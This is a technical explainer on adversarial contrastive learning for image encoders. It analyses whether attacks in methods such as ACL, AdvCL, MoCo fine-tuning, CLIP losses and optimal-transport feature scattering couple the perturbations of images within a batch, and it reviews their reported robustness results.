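$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\;\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell_{\text{NT}}(\tilde{x}+\delta,\; \tilde{x}'+\delta')$$

Here each symbol stands for all the images in the mini-batch. Jiang and colleagues took five PGD steps per batch of 512 images and trained for 1,000 epochs. The variants that mix clean and perturbed images use the same convolutional weights for both, but separate batch-normalisation parameters for each.

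### Does ACL's one-view variant couple images?

NT-Xent compares each view with all the other views in the batch. When both views are perturbed, every negative is a perturbed view of another image, so the two-view attack couples the perturbations of all images in the batch. The same is true of the dual-stream variant, whose attack acts only on the perturbed stream.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska classify the one-view variant as instance-wise, which fits an attack on one image while the rest of the batch stays clean. But the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues perturbs a whole mini-batch. Under the standard reading of NT-Xent, the denominators then include one perturbed view of every image, so the one-view variant is jointly coupled as well. With a batch of 512, each denominator has 1,023 terms, 511 of which are perturbed views of other images. Jiang and colleagues name NT-Xent without writing out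 its denominator, so an implementation that kept the other images clean would also be consistent with their description.

In a two-image example with $\tau = 0.5$, the clean views lie at 0 and 60 degrees, and each perturbed view starts at its clean partner. The summed NT-Xent loss of the four views is 2.206. Turning either perturbed view 10 degrees towards the other image raises the loss to 2.500, and turning both raises it to 2.798. The four-evaluation check, computed from the unrounded losses, gives a coupling of 0.003, which is less than 1% of the total increase of 0.592.

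*Towards Robust Foundation Models*, an ICLR Blogposts explainer on ACL, gives a formula and code that differ on whether the other images in the batch are perturbed. The formula defines the denominator over the unperturbed views in the batch, which, read literally, would keep the other images clean even in the two-view attack. The code for the training loss takes its adversarial negatives from the other images' perturbed embeddings, so an attack that maximises this loss over a batch is jointly coupled.

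### What ACL gained

Jiang and colleagues started from each encoder and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 with supervised adversarial training. Robust accuracy is accuracy on images perturbed by PGD. Selfie was the best single task in an earlier method of robust pre-training without labels.

| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | 79.90% | 49.36% |
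| Selfie | 80.05% | 49.83% |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| ACL, both views perturbed | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| ACL, one view perturbed | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| ACL, dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

ACL's best variant beat the earlier method by 2.99 points of robust accuracy. Most of the robustness comes from the supervised adversarial training that follows, since a network with no pre-training reaches 49.36%. But pre-training makes that stage much faster. The network with dual-stream pre-training reached 47.38% robust accuracy on validation images after one epoch, while the randomly initialised network took 74 epochs longer to reach that level.

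The one-view variant outperformed the two-view variant, although the latter has twice as many perturbed companions in each denominator. Jiang and colleagues suggest that requiring two worst-case views to agree is too demanding and damages the features. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because the one-view variant also keeps a clean view in the loss.

Batch normalisation had a much larger effect than the choice of variant. When clean and perturbed images shared one set of batch normalisation parameters, robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 35.60% for the one-view variant and 40.10% for the dual stream, both worse than with no pre-training. Using separate sets raised the scores by 16.5 and 12.7 points, respectively.

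Jiang and colleagues compared the two sets of normalisation parameters by fitting an ordinary linear classifier to the frozen dual-stream encoder, using the same convolutional weights each time. With the clean set, the classifier labelled 91.02% of clean images and 0.20% of attacked images correctly. With the adversarial set, it labelled 79.76% and 30.31% correctly. An encoder loaded with the clean set therefore lacks nearly all of the robustness it has with the adversarial set.

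ACL helped most when labels were scarce. In a semi-supervised experiment on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels, robust accuracy was 50.67% with ACL, 37.75% with Selfie and 30.46% without pre-training. The semi-supervised method first trains a classifier on the labelled images and then uses its predictions as labels for the rest. These labels were 86.73% accurate with ACL, 46.75% with Selfie and 37.67% without pre-training. The results don't include plain SimCLR, which also learns useful features without labels, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the attack.

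### AdvCL's views and pseudo-labels

Adversarially fine-tuning a whole network takes a lot of compute, and every user of the encoder has to repeat it. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked for an encoder that stays robust when the user only fits a linear classifier to clean images. Their method, AdvCL, changes both the views in the contrastive loss and the training signal.

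AdvCL perturbs the full original image $x$ and keeps two randomly altered copies as clean views. Earlier methods perturb a randomly cropped and recoloured view. Fan and colleagues objected that a crop may show only a small part of the image, whereas an attacker at test time perturbs all of it.

It also adds a fourth view made from the image's high-frequency component, which contains edges and fine texture. The method makes this view by taking the Fourier transform of the image, deleting all frequencies less than 8 units from the centre of the spectrum and transforming the result back. For a 32-by-32 image, this removes about a fifth of the frequencies, including the overall brightness and the broad shapes. Fan and colleagues chose this view because earlier work found that high frequencies help networks generalise and that attackers concentrate on them.

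The four views $v_1,\dots,v_4$ of an image enter the loss

$$\ell(v_1,\dots,v_4) = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j\neq i} \log \frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}(i)} \exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains every view of every image in the batch except $v_i$. The attack raises this loss by changing the one view $x+\delta$.

AdvCL adds the new training signal because contrastive training doesn't teach the encoder to separate classes. A network pretrained without labels turns each image into features, and a clustering algorithm sorts the features into $K$ groups. AdvCL then adds ordinary adversarial training with the group numbers as labels. It repeats this for five values of $K$ from 2 to 500 and averages the losses. This part of AdvCL is instance-wise because it finds each image's perturbation from a loss on that image alone.

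### The companions in AdvCL's denominator

The appendix to Petrov and Kwiatkowska's framework gives AdvCL a different denominator from the one in the original paper. Their version is fixed-companion because the denominator sums over only the two clean alterations of each image. A pair can therefore appear in the numerator but not the denominator, so the fraction can exceed 1, which is impossible in an ordinary contrastive loss.

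*AdvCL* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) states that with $m$ views and $b$ images, the denominator has $bm-1$ terms, including the perturbed view of every other image. Its contrastive attack is therefore jointly coupled by the original definition. The training command in the published code uses batches of 512, so each denominator has 2,047 terms, about a quarter of which are perturbed views of other images.

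The formula for the full training objective is less clear, because it places a separate maximum over $\delta$ inside an average over images. With a coupled loss, the best $\delta$ for one image depends on the perturbations of the other images in the batch, so it isn't defined until those are fixed. One implementation could update all the images together, using their current perturbed views, while another could maximise the loss for each image with the others left clean. Only the first would make the perturbations depend on one another.

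For a batch of $N$ images, the attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Terms in each denominator | Perturbed views of other images | Class in the framework | Result of the coupling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAE | $N$ | $N-1$ | Batch-wise | Jointly coupled, but one FGSM step doesn't use it |
| ACL, one view perturbed | $2N-1$ | $N-1$ | Instance-wise | Jointly coupled if the attack runs on the whole batch |
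| ACL, both views perturbed or dual stream | $2N-1$ | $2N-2$ | Batch-wise | Jointly coupled |
| AdvCL, original definition | $4N-1$ | $N-1$ | Batch-wise | Jointly coupled |
| AdvCL, framework's formula | $2N$ | 0 | Batch-wise | Fixed-companion |

Researchers disagree about the label as well. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* groups AdvCL with the methods that use an "instance-wise attack".

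### What AdvCL gained

Fan and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it with clean CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked the combined model with 20-step PGD and with Auto-Attack, a stronger test that combines several attacks. RoCL is Kim and colleagues' method.

| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Auto-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 79.77% | 44.40% | 42.22% |
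| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 28.38% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% |

PGD is a weaker attack than Auto-Attack and overstates AdvCL's advantage. AdvCL's lead over ACL falls from 7.6 points under PGD to 3.4 under Auto-Attack, and its lead over supervised adversarial training falls from 6.1 points to 0.4. Matching supervised training without labels was still an achievement. RoCL's score drops even more than AdvCL's, by 11 points between the two attacks.

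Results for the same method also vary between papers. Fan and colleagues report 42.87% under PGD for a frozen ACL encoder with an ordinary linear classifier, while Jiang and colleagues had reported 30.31% for theirs. This difference of more than 12 points is larger than AdvCL's lead over ACL or supervised adversarial training under either attack.

The choice of pre-training matters much less with adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. Under Auto-Attack, AdvCL then scored 49.77%, ACL 49.27% and RoCL 47.88%. Under PGD, AdvCL had no advantage over ACL, scoring 52.77% against 52.82%.

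Fan and colleagues also trained AdvCL with different sets of views and measured accuracy with a linear classifier:

| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbed crop, one clean crop | 77.07% | 42.12% |
| Two perturbed crops | 73.12% | 42.48% |
| Two perturbed and two clean crops | 74.22% | 43.51% |
| Perturbed full image, two clean crops | 80.17% | 50.19% |
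| The same, with the high-frequency view | 80.85% | 50.45% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from perturbing the full image instead of a crop. The high-frequency view, which the paper presents as one of its main contributions, adds 0.26 points under PGD. Removing the pseudo-labels has a larger effect, lowering accuracy under PGD from 50.45% to 48.89% and clean accuracy from 80.85% to 77.73%. Clustering features from a network trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 50.10% under PGD, so little of the gain depends on the ImageNet features used in the full version.

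The first two rows of the table correspond to ACL's one-view and two-view variants. Perturbing a second view changed robust accuracy by only 0.36 points here, in the opposite direction from Jiang and colleagues' result. The number of perturbed companions therefore had no consistent effect across these two sets of experiments. A direct test of coupling would keep the views and the number of steps fixed and change only whether the companions in the attack's loss are clean or perturbed.

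### Later methods built on ACL

PGD makes ACL slow because every PGD step needs another forward and backward pass. ICLR Blogposts describe two methods from 2023 that build on ACL. Robustness-aware Coreset Selection (RCS) speeds up training by choosing, without labels, a subset of the training data that preserves robustness. It was the first method to make ACL practical on ImageNet-1K. RCS doesn't change the attack's loss, so the coupling test gives the same result as for ACL, although only images in the selected subset can be companions.

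Adversarial Invariant Regularization (AIR) adds a term to ACL's training loss. The term penalises the encoder when the agreement between an image and its perturbed view depends on which random alteration produced that view. AIR turns agreement into a probability by dividing by a sum over the batch:

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(f(x_i), f(\hat{x}_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(f(x_k), f(\hat{x}_k))/\tau)}$$

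This sum links different images even though it never compares them with each other. Suppose two images each have a similarity of 0.9 to their own perturbed views, and $\tau = 0.5$. Both probabilities are 0.5. If the attack lowers the second similarity to 0.5, the first image's probability rises to 0.69, although the first image hasn't changed. An attack that raised AIR's term would therefore have a jointly coupled loss. However, AIR finds its perturbations with ACL's contrastive loss and uses the extra term only to train the encoder.

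### The same test for image–text models

The contrastive loss of models such as CLIP has two halves. The image-to-caption half measures how well the model matches each image to its caption, and its denominator sums over captions. The caption-to-image half measures how well the model matches each caption to its image, and its denominator sums over images. If an attacker perturbs only the images, each term in the image-to-caption half contains one perturbed image and a set of fixed captions, so that half is a fixed-companion loss. The caption-to-image half is jointly coupled because each denominator includes every perturbed image.

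Suppose two images each score 3 with their own caption and 1 with the other, after division by $\tau$. For the first caption, the loss is 0.127 and the second image's share of the denominator is 0.119. If the attack raises the second image's score with that caption to 2, the loss rises to 0.313 and the share to 0.269. The gradient for the first image's score in this term is the negative of the second image's share, so it more than doubles in size. In the image-to-caption half, the first image's loss and gradient don't change.

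Whether the attack is batch-wise can therefore depend on what the attacker perturbs and which half of the loss the code uses. If the attacker perturbs the captions as well as the images, both halves couple the perturbations across the batch. When CLIP is used as a classifier with one fixed caption per class, an attack on the images needs only the image-to-caption half. This is an ordinary instance-wise attack, because the best perturbation of an image doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

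### Coupling without negative pairs

An attack on an encoder's training loss can couple images even when the loss uses no negatives. One example of such a loss is Barlow Twins, which both *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) and *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) cite. It brings two views of each image together and penalises correlation between different coordinates of the embedding. It measures each correlation over the whole batch and then squares it, which produces terms that depend on more than one image.

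In simplified form, the penalty for two images is $((u_1+u_2)/2)^2$, where $u_i$ is the product of two embedding coordinates for image $i$. Its mixed derivative is 1/2, so the images are coupled. If $u_1 = 0.5$ and $u_2 = 0.2$, the attacker raises the penalty by increasing $u_1$. If the second image's perturbation has moved $u_2$ to −0.8, the attacker has to decrease $u_1$ instead.

BYOL, another method without negatives, compares only the two views of the same image. This loss is separable, so any coupling between images would have to come from batch normalisation inside the network.

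## Whether training on batch-wise attacks makes encoders more robust

Petrov and Kwiatkowska fine-tuned the MoCo v2 encoder against three attacks, and training against the batch-wise one gave the best or joint best score on every label-free measure they used. They read this as support for earlier methods that attack a batch loss, such as ACL and AdvCL. But the three attacks use different losses, and the batch-wise loss for MoCo v2 is separable, so the gain is not evidence that coupling helps.

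### Measuring robustness without labels

Encoders do not predict a class, so evaluating their robustness requires measuring distances between representations. These distances are hard to compare across encoders because each encoder scales its outputs differently. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore express the effect of an attack relative to the distances between the representations of ordinary images.

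The universal quantile measures an untargeted attack. It is the share of pairs of clean images whose representations are no further apart than those of the attacked image and its clean version. A universal quantile of 99.9% means the attack has moved the representation further than the distance between almost any two clean images. The relative quantile measures a targeted attack, and is the remaining distance to the target divided by the original distance. In the two-pixel example of a targeted step, where the distance fell from 0.632 to 0.576, the relative quantile is 91%.

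Quantiles ignore the fact that some regions of the representation space are more crowded than others. Breakaway risk takes this into account. It is the probability that the worst perturbation $\hat{x}$ of an image $x$ ends up closer to a randomly chosen other image $x'$ than to $x$ itself:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[d(f(\hat{x}), f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}), f(x))\big]$$

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is a stricter measure than breakaway risk. It is the share of attacked images whose nearest clean image in the whole dataset is still their own original. A single closer image counts as a failure, so an encoder can have a tiny breakaway risk and a nearest-neighbour accuracy of zero. For example, in a dataset of a million images, a breakaway risk of 0.254% means that, on average, about 2,540 other images are closer to an attacked image than its own original is.

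Overlap risk concerns two images that the attacker moves towards each other. Let $\hat{x}^{\to x'}$ be $x$ after an attack towards $x'$, and $\hat{x}'^{\to x}$ the reverse. The adversarial margin is

$$\frac{d(f(x), f(\hat{x}'^{\to x})) - d(f(x), f(\hat{x}^{\to x'}))}{d(f(x), f(x'))}$$

and the overlap risk is the probability that this margin is negative. Suppose that two representations lie on a line at 0 and 10. If the attacks move them to 4 and 7, the margin is (7 − 4)/10, or 30%. If the attacks move them to 6 and 5, they have passed each other and the margin is −10%.

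All these measures rely on gradient attacks, which may miss the worst perturbation. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore also use a certification method called center smoothing. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times and bounds, with high probability, the radius of a ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations (smaller is better).

Their tables also give an average certified radius, which does need labels. It comes from a linear classifier (a linear probe) on top of the encoder, and measures how far an image can move in pixel space before the classifier's majority answer under noise could change. The average covers only correctly classified images, so misclassifying the difficult ones can raise it.

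The impersonation test is closest to a real attack. It uses pairs of cat and dog photographs that the encoder's own linear probe classifies correctly. It runs the impersonation attack in both directions and counts how often the probe then gives the wrong animal.

### The MoCo v2 experiment

Petrov and Kwiatkowska started from a ResNet-50 encoder that had trained for 200 epochs and continued its training on ImageNet for ten more. In all three versions, the encoder minimised MoCo v2's contrastive loss on clean and perturbed images together. The versions differed in how the attacker chose the perturbations:

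- The targeted attack moved each image towards the clean representation of its neighbour in the batch.
- The untargeted attack moved each image away from its own clean representation.
- The batch-wise attack raised the contrastive loss.

The steps in this table are those of the test attack, and the MoCo v2 column is the original encoder without the extra epochs.

| Measure | Better | MoCo v2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Batch-wise |
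|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy, 25 steps | Higher | 0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Breakaway risk, 25 steps | Lower | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Overlap risk, 10 steps | Lower | 91.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median adversarial margin, 10 steps | Higher | −16.5% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 76.0% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | Lower | 99.9% | 75.4% | 30.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps | Higher | 20.5% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 71.7% |
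| Average certified radius | Higher | 56.3% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| Linear-probe accuracy, clean images | Higher | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | Lower | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation, 10 steps | Lower | 62.8% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | Lower | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

The gap of 28.8 points in nearest-neighbour accuracy between the untargeted and batch-wise versions is too large to come from the choice of test images. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points. The batch-wise version did better even though the test used the untargeted attack with Euclidean distance, the kind of attack that the untargeted version had trained on. But the table gives one trained encoder per attack, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

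The improvement is much smaller in the impersonation test. After 50 steps, the batch-wise and untargeted versions perform about the same, and both are less than five points better than the original encoder. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that the successful perturbations of the fine-tuned encoders look less like noise and sometimes resemble features of the target animal, so a person might notice them.

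On 200 images, the fine-tuned encoders also had three times the certified accuracy of MoCo v2 at a Euclidean radius of 0.935. At small radii, the batch-wise version had lower certified accuracy than the other two, consistent with its lower accuracy on clean images.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska write that the worst fine-tuned encoder beats the best standard one on every label-free measure. Their figures support this with one exception, a standard SimCLR encoder whose breakaway risk of 0.039% was below the targeted version's 0.049%. The same encoder can also rank very differently on different measures. Among the standard self-supervised encoders, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk.

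### Whether the perturbations interact

The coupling test has already shown that the batch-wise attack on MoCo v2 raises a separable loss. With $\hat{q}_i$ as the representation of the perturbed view (the query), $k_i$ as that of the image's clean second view (the positive key) and $u_m$ as the stored keys from earlier batches, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\frac{\exp(\hat{q}_i^\top k_i/\tau)}{\exp(\hat{q}_i^\top k_i/\tau) + \sum_m \exp(\hat{q}_i^\top u_m/\tau)}$$

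Each term contains only one perturbed image, and the training loop adds only clean keys to the queue. A perturbation in one step can affect later steps only by changing the encoder's parameters.

Batch normalisation could still couple the images if the attack ran in training mode. But the targeted and untargeted attacks use the same encoder, so this coupling would occur in all three versions and wouldn't by itself explain why one did better.

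Using other images as reference points doesn't explain the ranking well either. The targeted attack uses another, clean image from the batch and the untargeted attack uses none, yet the untargeted attack did better on nearly every measure.

### Other explanations for the gain

In the batch-wise version, the attacker raises the same loss that the encoder is trained to lower, which matches the min-max form of adversarial training. In the other two versions, the attacker changes a distance between representations while the encoder is trained on the contrastive loss, so the perturbed images may not be the ones on which that loss is highest. This mismatch could produce the gap even without any interaction between images.

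The batch-wise version may also have traded more accuracy for more robustness. Its linear-probe accuracy was 2.7 points lower than the untargeted version's. A stronger untargeted attack might have produced the same trade-off. One could test this by raising the untargeted attack's budget until the clean accuracies match, then comparing nearest-neighbour accuracy again.

Later work on CLIP encoders shows how much the training objective can matter when the attack stays the same. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, compare their method with an earlier one called FARE. Both look for the perturbation that moves an image's embedding furthest from the one the original, frozen encoder gives it. LORE adds a limit on how far the embeddings of clean images may drift:

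$$\|f_\theta(x) - f_0(x)\|^2 \le \rho\,\|f_0(x)\|^2$$

where $f_0$ is the original encoder. Khodabandeh and colleagues report that LORE is consistently more robust than FARE without losing clean accuracy. Raising $\rho$ gives more robustness and less clean accuracy. The attack treats each image separately in both methods, so coupling cannot account for the difference. A limit of this kind would also help in comparing attacks at equal clean accuracy.

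### How far the test attacks could move a pixel

The label-free tests used a budget of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale, and ran 25 steps of 0.001. A pixel could therefore move at most 0.025 from its random starting point, which is half the budget. Crossing the full allowed range would take 100 steps. Breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy were thus measured under an attack that ran too few steps to find the worst perturbation.

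This problem is worse for overlap risk. Ten steps move a pixel by at most 0.01, while the random start has already moved it by 0.025 on average. The zero overlap risk of all three fine-tuned encoders may partly show that they tolerate random noise.

The number of steps also affects the quantiles. On the untargeted version, the universal quantile was 0% after ten steps, 0.7% after 30 and 30.4% after 50. On the original MoCo v2, doubling the budget made the targeted attack slightly less successful, raising the relative quantile after 50 steps from 20.5% to 21.9%. An attack that found the best perturbation could not do worse with a larger budget, because every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed.

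The impersonation attack was probably stronger. The impersonation examples in the paper's appendix use steps of 0.01, so each step can move a pixel ten times as far as in the label-free tests. If the success rates come from the same setting, the larger steps could explain why the batch-wise version's advantage is large in nearest-neighbour accuracy and almost absent in impersonation.

### The MoCo v3 experiment

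Petrov and Kwiatkowska repeated the fine-tuning on MoCo v3 with a small vision transformer instead of a ResNet. They used the same three attacks and again trained for ten epochs.

| Measure | Better | MoCo v3 | Targeted | Untargeted | Batch-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy, 25 steps | Higher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Breakaway risk, 25 steps | Lower | 0.230% | 0.406% | 0.401% | 0.285% |
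| Overlap risk, 10 steps | Lower | 62.8% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Universal quantile, 10 steps | Lower | 99.0% | 36.0% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | Lower | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Relative quantile, 10 steps | Higher | 63.2% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps | Higher | 20.3% | 31.3% | 30.6% | 26.2% |
| Linear-probe accuracy, clean images | Higher | 68.6% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 65.3% |
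| Impersonation, 3 steps | Lower | 21.0% | 38.3% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | Lower | 90.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

The advantage of the batch-wise version depends on stopping the attack early. It is the most robust of the three fine-tuned encoders after ten targeted steps but the least robust after 50. Under the untargeted attack, it has a large lead at ten steps that disappears by 50. The number of steps also helps explain why overlap risk improved while breakaway risk got worse, because the overlap test stops at ten steps and the breakaway test at 25.

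Impersonation became easier after fine-tuning, even though targeted attacks on ordinary photographs ended further from their targets. So a larger distance from the target doesn't guarantee that a classifier is harder to fool. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call for measures that better predict robustness on later tasks. They suggest the learning rate may have been too low, although they had already raised it tenfold for this experiment.

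MoCo v3 has no queue and takes its negatives from the current batch, so the perturbations of different images could interact. The training loss adds two terms for the perturbed images. In the first, each perturbed image is a query and all the keys are clean, so this is a fixed-companion loss. In the second, the perturbed images are the keys, so every denominator contains all of them and the term is jointly coupled. The pseudocode passes both views to the attack function but doesn't show which of these terms the attack increases.

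The batch-wise attack produces its clearest gain with MoCo v2, where the perturbations don't interact, and weaker results with MoCo v3, where they may. This doesn't show that interaction is harmful, because the two experiments also differ in network, learning rate and contrastive method.

### The control that would isolate coupling

A direct test needs two versions of the same contrastive attack, one that computes the loss with the other examples in the batch perturbed and a control that leaves them clean. The test would work with an encoder that takes its negatives from the batch, such as SimCLR. It wouldn't work with MoCo v2, which takes its negatives from a queue, because the two versions would be identical.

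For the contrastive loss whose gradient was derived earlier, the control requires a small change. The gradient for the perturbed embedding $z_k$ uses its share $p_{ik}$ of the denominator for each clean view $c_i$. The control replaces every other perturbed embedding $z_j$ in that denominator with $z_j^0$, its value before the attack:

$$\tilde{p}_{ik} = \frac{\exp(z_k^\top c_i/\tau)}{\exp(z_k^\top c_i/\tau) + \sum_{j\neq k}\exp((z_j^0)^\top c_i/\tau)}$$

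The rest of the gradient formula stays the same. Each image still acts as a negative for the others, so the change removes only the interaction between perturbations. In the earlier example with two images, changing the second image moved the weights in the first image's gradient from 0.269 and 0.269 to 0.378 and 0.5. Under the control, both weights would stay at 0.269.

The batch-wise and instance-wise attacks should use the same budget, step size and random starts, and both should run batch normalisation in evaluation mode. They need several steps, because a single step from the clean images gives the same perturbations in both. The encoder should then train on the perturbed images with the same loss in each case, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the attack with that of the training objective.

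A further version could remove the negatives from the attack, to test whether they help even when they stay clean. Kim and colleagues came close to this with RoCL, where an attack based on mean squared error gave nearly the same robust accuracy as the contrastive attack.

The effect of coupling may be small, since it accounted for only 1% or 2% of the increase in loss in the two-image examples. For scores like those above, the standard error of a difference in nearest-neighbour accuracy is about 2.1 points with 1,000 independent test images per encoder and about 0.7 points with 10,000. The experiment would also need several training runs per version, because more test images don't reduce the variation between runs.

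### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations of self-supervised encoders are more relevant to the alternative explanations than to coupling. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compares seven self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all with standard training. The attacks either perturb each image separately or apply one perturbation across the dataset. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy list the individual methods in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, and none is batch-coupled.

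Their results do show why MoCo v2 and MoCo v3 are hard to compare. Averaged over the attacks, MoCo v2 lost 52% of its clean accuracy and MoCo v3 lost 46%, both with a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer of similar size, MoCo v3 lost 61%. The architecture could therefore explain part of MoCo v3's weak result in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's experiment. The effect varies by method, since DINO, another self-supervised encoder, was more robust with a transformer.

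Çağatan and colleagues also found that training batch size had little effect on BYOL's robustness. Under attacks on individual images, accuracy fell by 57% for the model trained with batches of 128 and by 56% for the one trained with batches of 512. BYOL uses no negative examples, so this result is weak evidence about how the other images in a batch affect robustness when training with a contrastive loss.

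They also found that, under attacks on separate images, the encoders' ranking on ImageNet closely matched their ranking on other datasets when only a linear classifier was added, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation fell to 0.12 when the whole network was fine-tuned. This limits what tests on a frozen encoder can predict. An advantage in nearest-neighbour accuracy, for example, might disappear once a user fine-tunes the encoder.

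Tests without a classifier are also used on medical images. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) measures how similar the embeddings of chest X-rays remain under six robustness tests. In the worst case, similarity fell to 0.33. The paper tests four encoders from a family that learns by predicting representations, and none was robust by default to realistic corruptions or black-box attacks.

FARE is an encoder that was adversarially fine-tuned with attacks on each image separately. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares image encoders in LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. On COCO captions, an attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered the score from 121.3 to 12.9 with the original CLIP encoder, and from 108.7 to 67.2 with FARE's encoder. Coupling perturbations across a batch is therefore not necessary for a large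 gain in robustness, although this comparison doesn't show whether it would add to that gain.

A defence can also introduce coupling. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) fine-tune two encoders with a classification loss that uses labels and a term that compares the distances between pairs of attacked images with those between their clean versions. This second term depends on the perturbations of both images, so an attack that tried to increase it would have a jointly coupled loss. However, they use it to train the encoders.

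## Attacks that move a whole set of samples as a distribution

An attacker can treat a batch of images as a sample from a distribution and try to move the whole distribution. The images interact only if the objective or constraint links them, for example through a distance between two sets of features, a term that depends on how densely the images lie, or a shared budget. The expected classification loss is also a function of a distribution, but it does not link the images because on a batch it is an average of terms that each depend on one image.

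### Optimal transport between clean and perturbed features

Optimal transport measures the distance between two sets of points by the cheapest way of moving one onto the other. Take $n$ clean images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their perturbed versions $x_1',\dots,x_n'$, and give each a mass of $1/n$. Let $C_{ij}$ be the cost of matching clean image $i$ with perturbed image $j$, and let $T_{ij}$ be the mass that moves between them. The distance is

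$$D = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad T_{ij}\ge 0,\;\; \sum_j T_{ij} = \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}$$

Because all the masses are equal, $D$ is the average cost of the best one-to-one matching.

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) uses this distance to perturb training images for a classifier. The cost is one minus the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, taken just before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The attack, feature scattering, moves all the images within their budgets to increase $D$.

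Suppose that a batch of two has these costs:

| | Perturbed image 1 | Perturbed image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Clean image 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Matching each image with itself gives an average distance of $(0.1+0.2)/2 = 0.15$, and swapping the matches gives 0.55, so $D = 0.15$. As long as the first matching gives the smallest average, each term of $D$ contains one perturbed image, so the loss is separable and is the loss of untargeted U-PGD with cosine distance.

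Now suppose that the attack has moved both images:

| | Perturbed image 1 | Perturbed image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Clean image 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Matching each image to its own clean features gives 0.55, while matching it to the other image's clean features gives 0.25, so $D$ takes the smaller value, 0.25. Each image has moved close to the other's clean features, so the set as a whole has changed much less than the individual images.

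Even after the swap, each term contains only one perturbed image. The coupling lies in the choice of matching, which depends on both perturbations. Taking the first table as the starting point and the second as the result of moving both images gives these distances:

| | Image 2 not moved | Image 2 moved |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 not moved | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Image 1 moved | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Either move alone raises $D$ by 0.20, but the two together raise it by only 0.10. The four-evaluation check gives $0.25 - 0.35 - 0.35 + 0.15 = -0.30$, so the loss is jointly coupled. The mixed derivative would not reveal this coupling, because it is zero wherever a small change leaves the best matching the same.

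### What entropic smoothing changes

Zhang and Wang computed the matching with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds $\lambda\sum_{ij} T_{ij}\log T_{ij}$ to the cost, with $\lambda = 0.01$ in their experiments. The extra term penalises plans that concentrate the mass, so every pair receives at least a little. For two images, setting the derivative to zero gives the share of the mass that stays with the images' own originals:

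$$s = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big((C_{11}+C_{22}-C_{12}-C_{21})/2\lambda\big)}$$

In the two tables above, the exponents are −40 and 30, so $s$ is practically 1 for the first table and 0 for the second, and smoothing has almost no effect. If the two matchings were nearly tied, with a difference of 0.02 in the bracket, $s$ would be 0.27. A small change to the second image's costs would then alter the weights in the first image's gradient.

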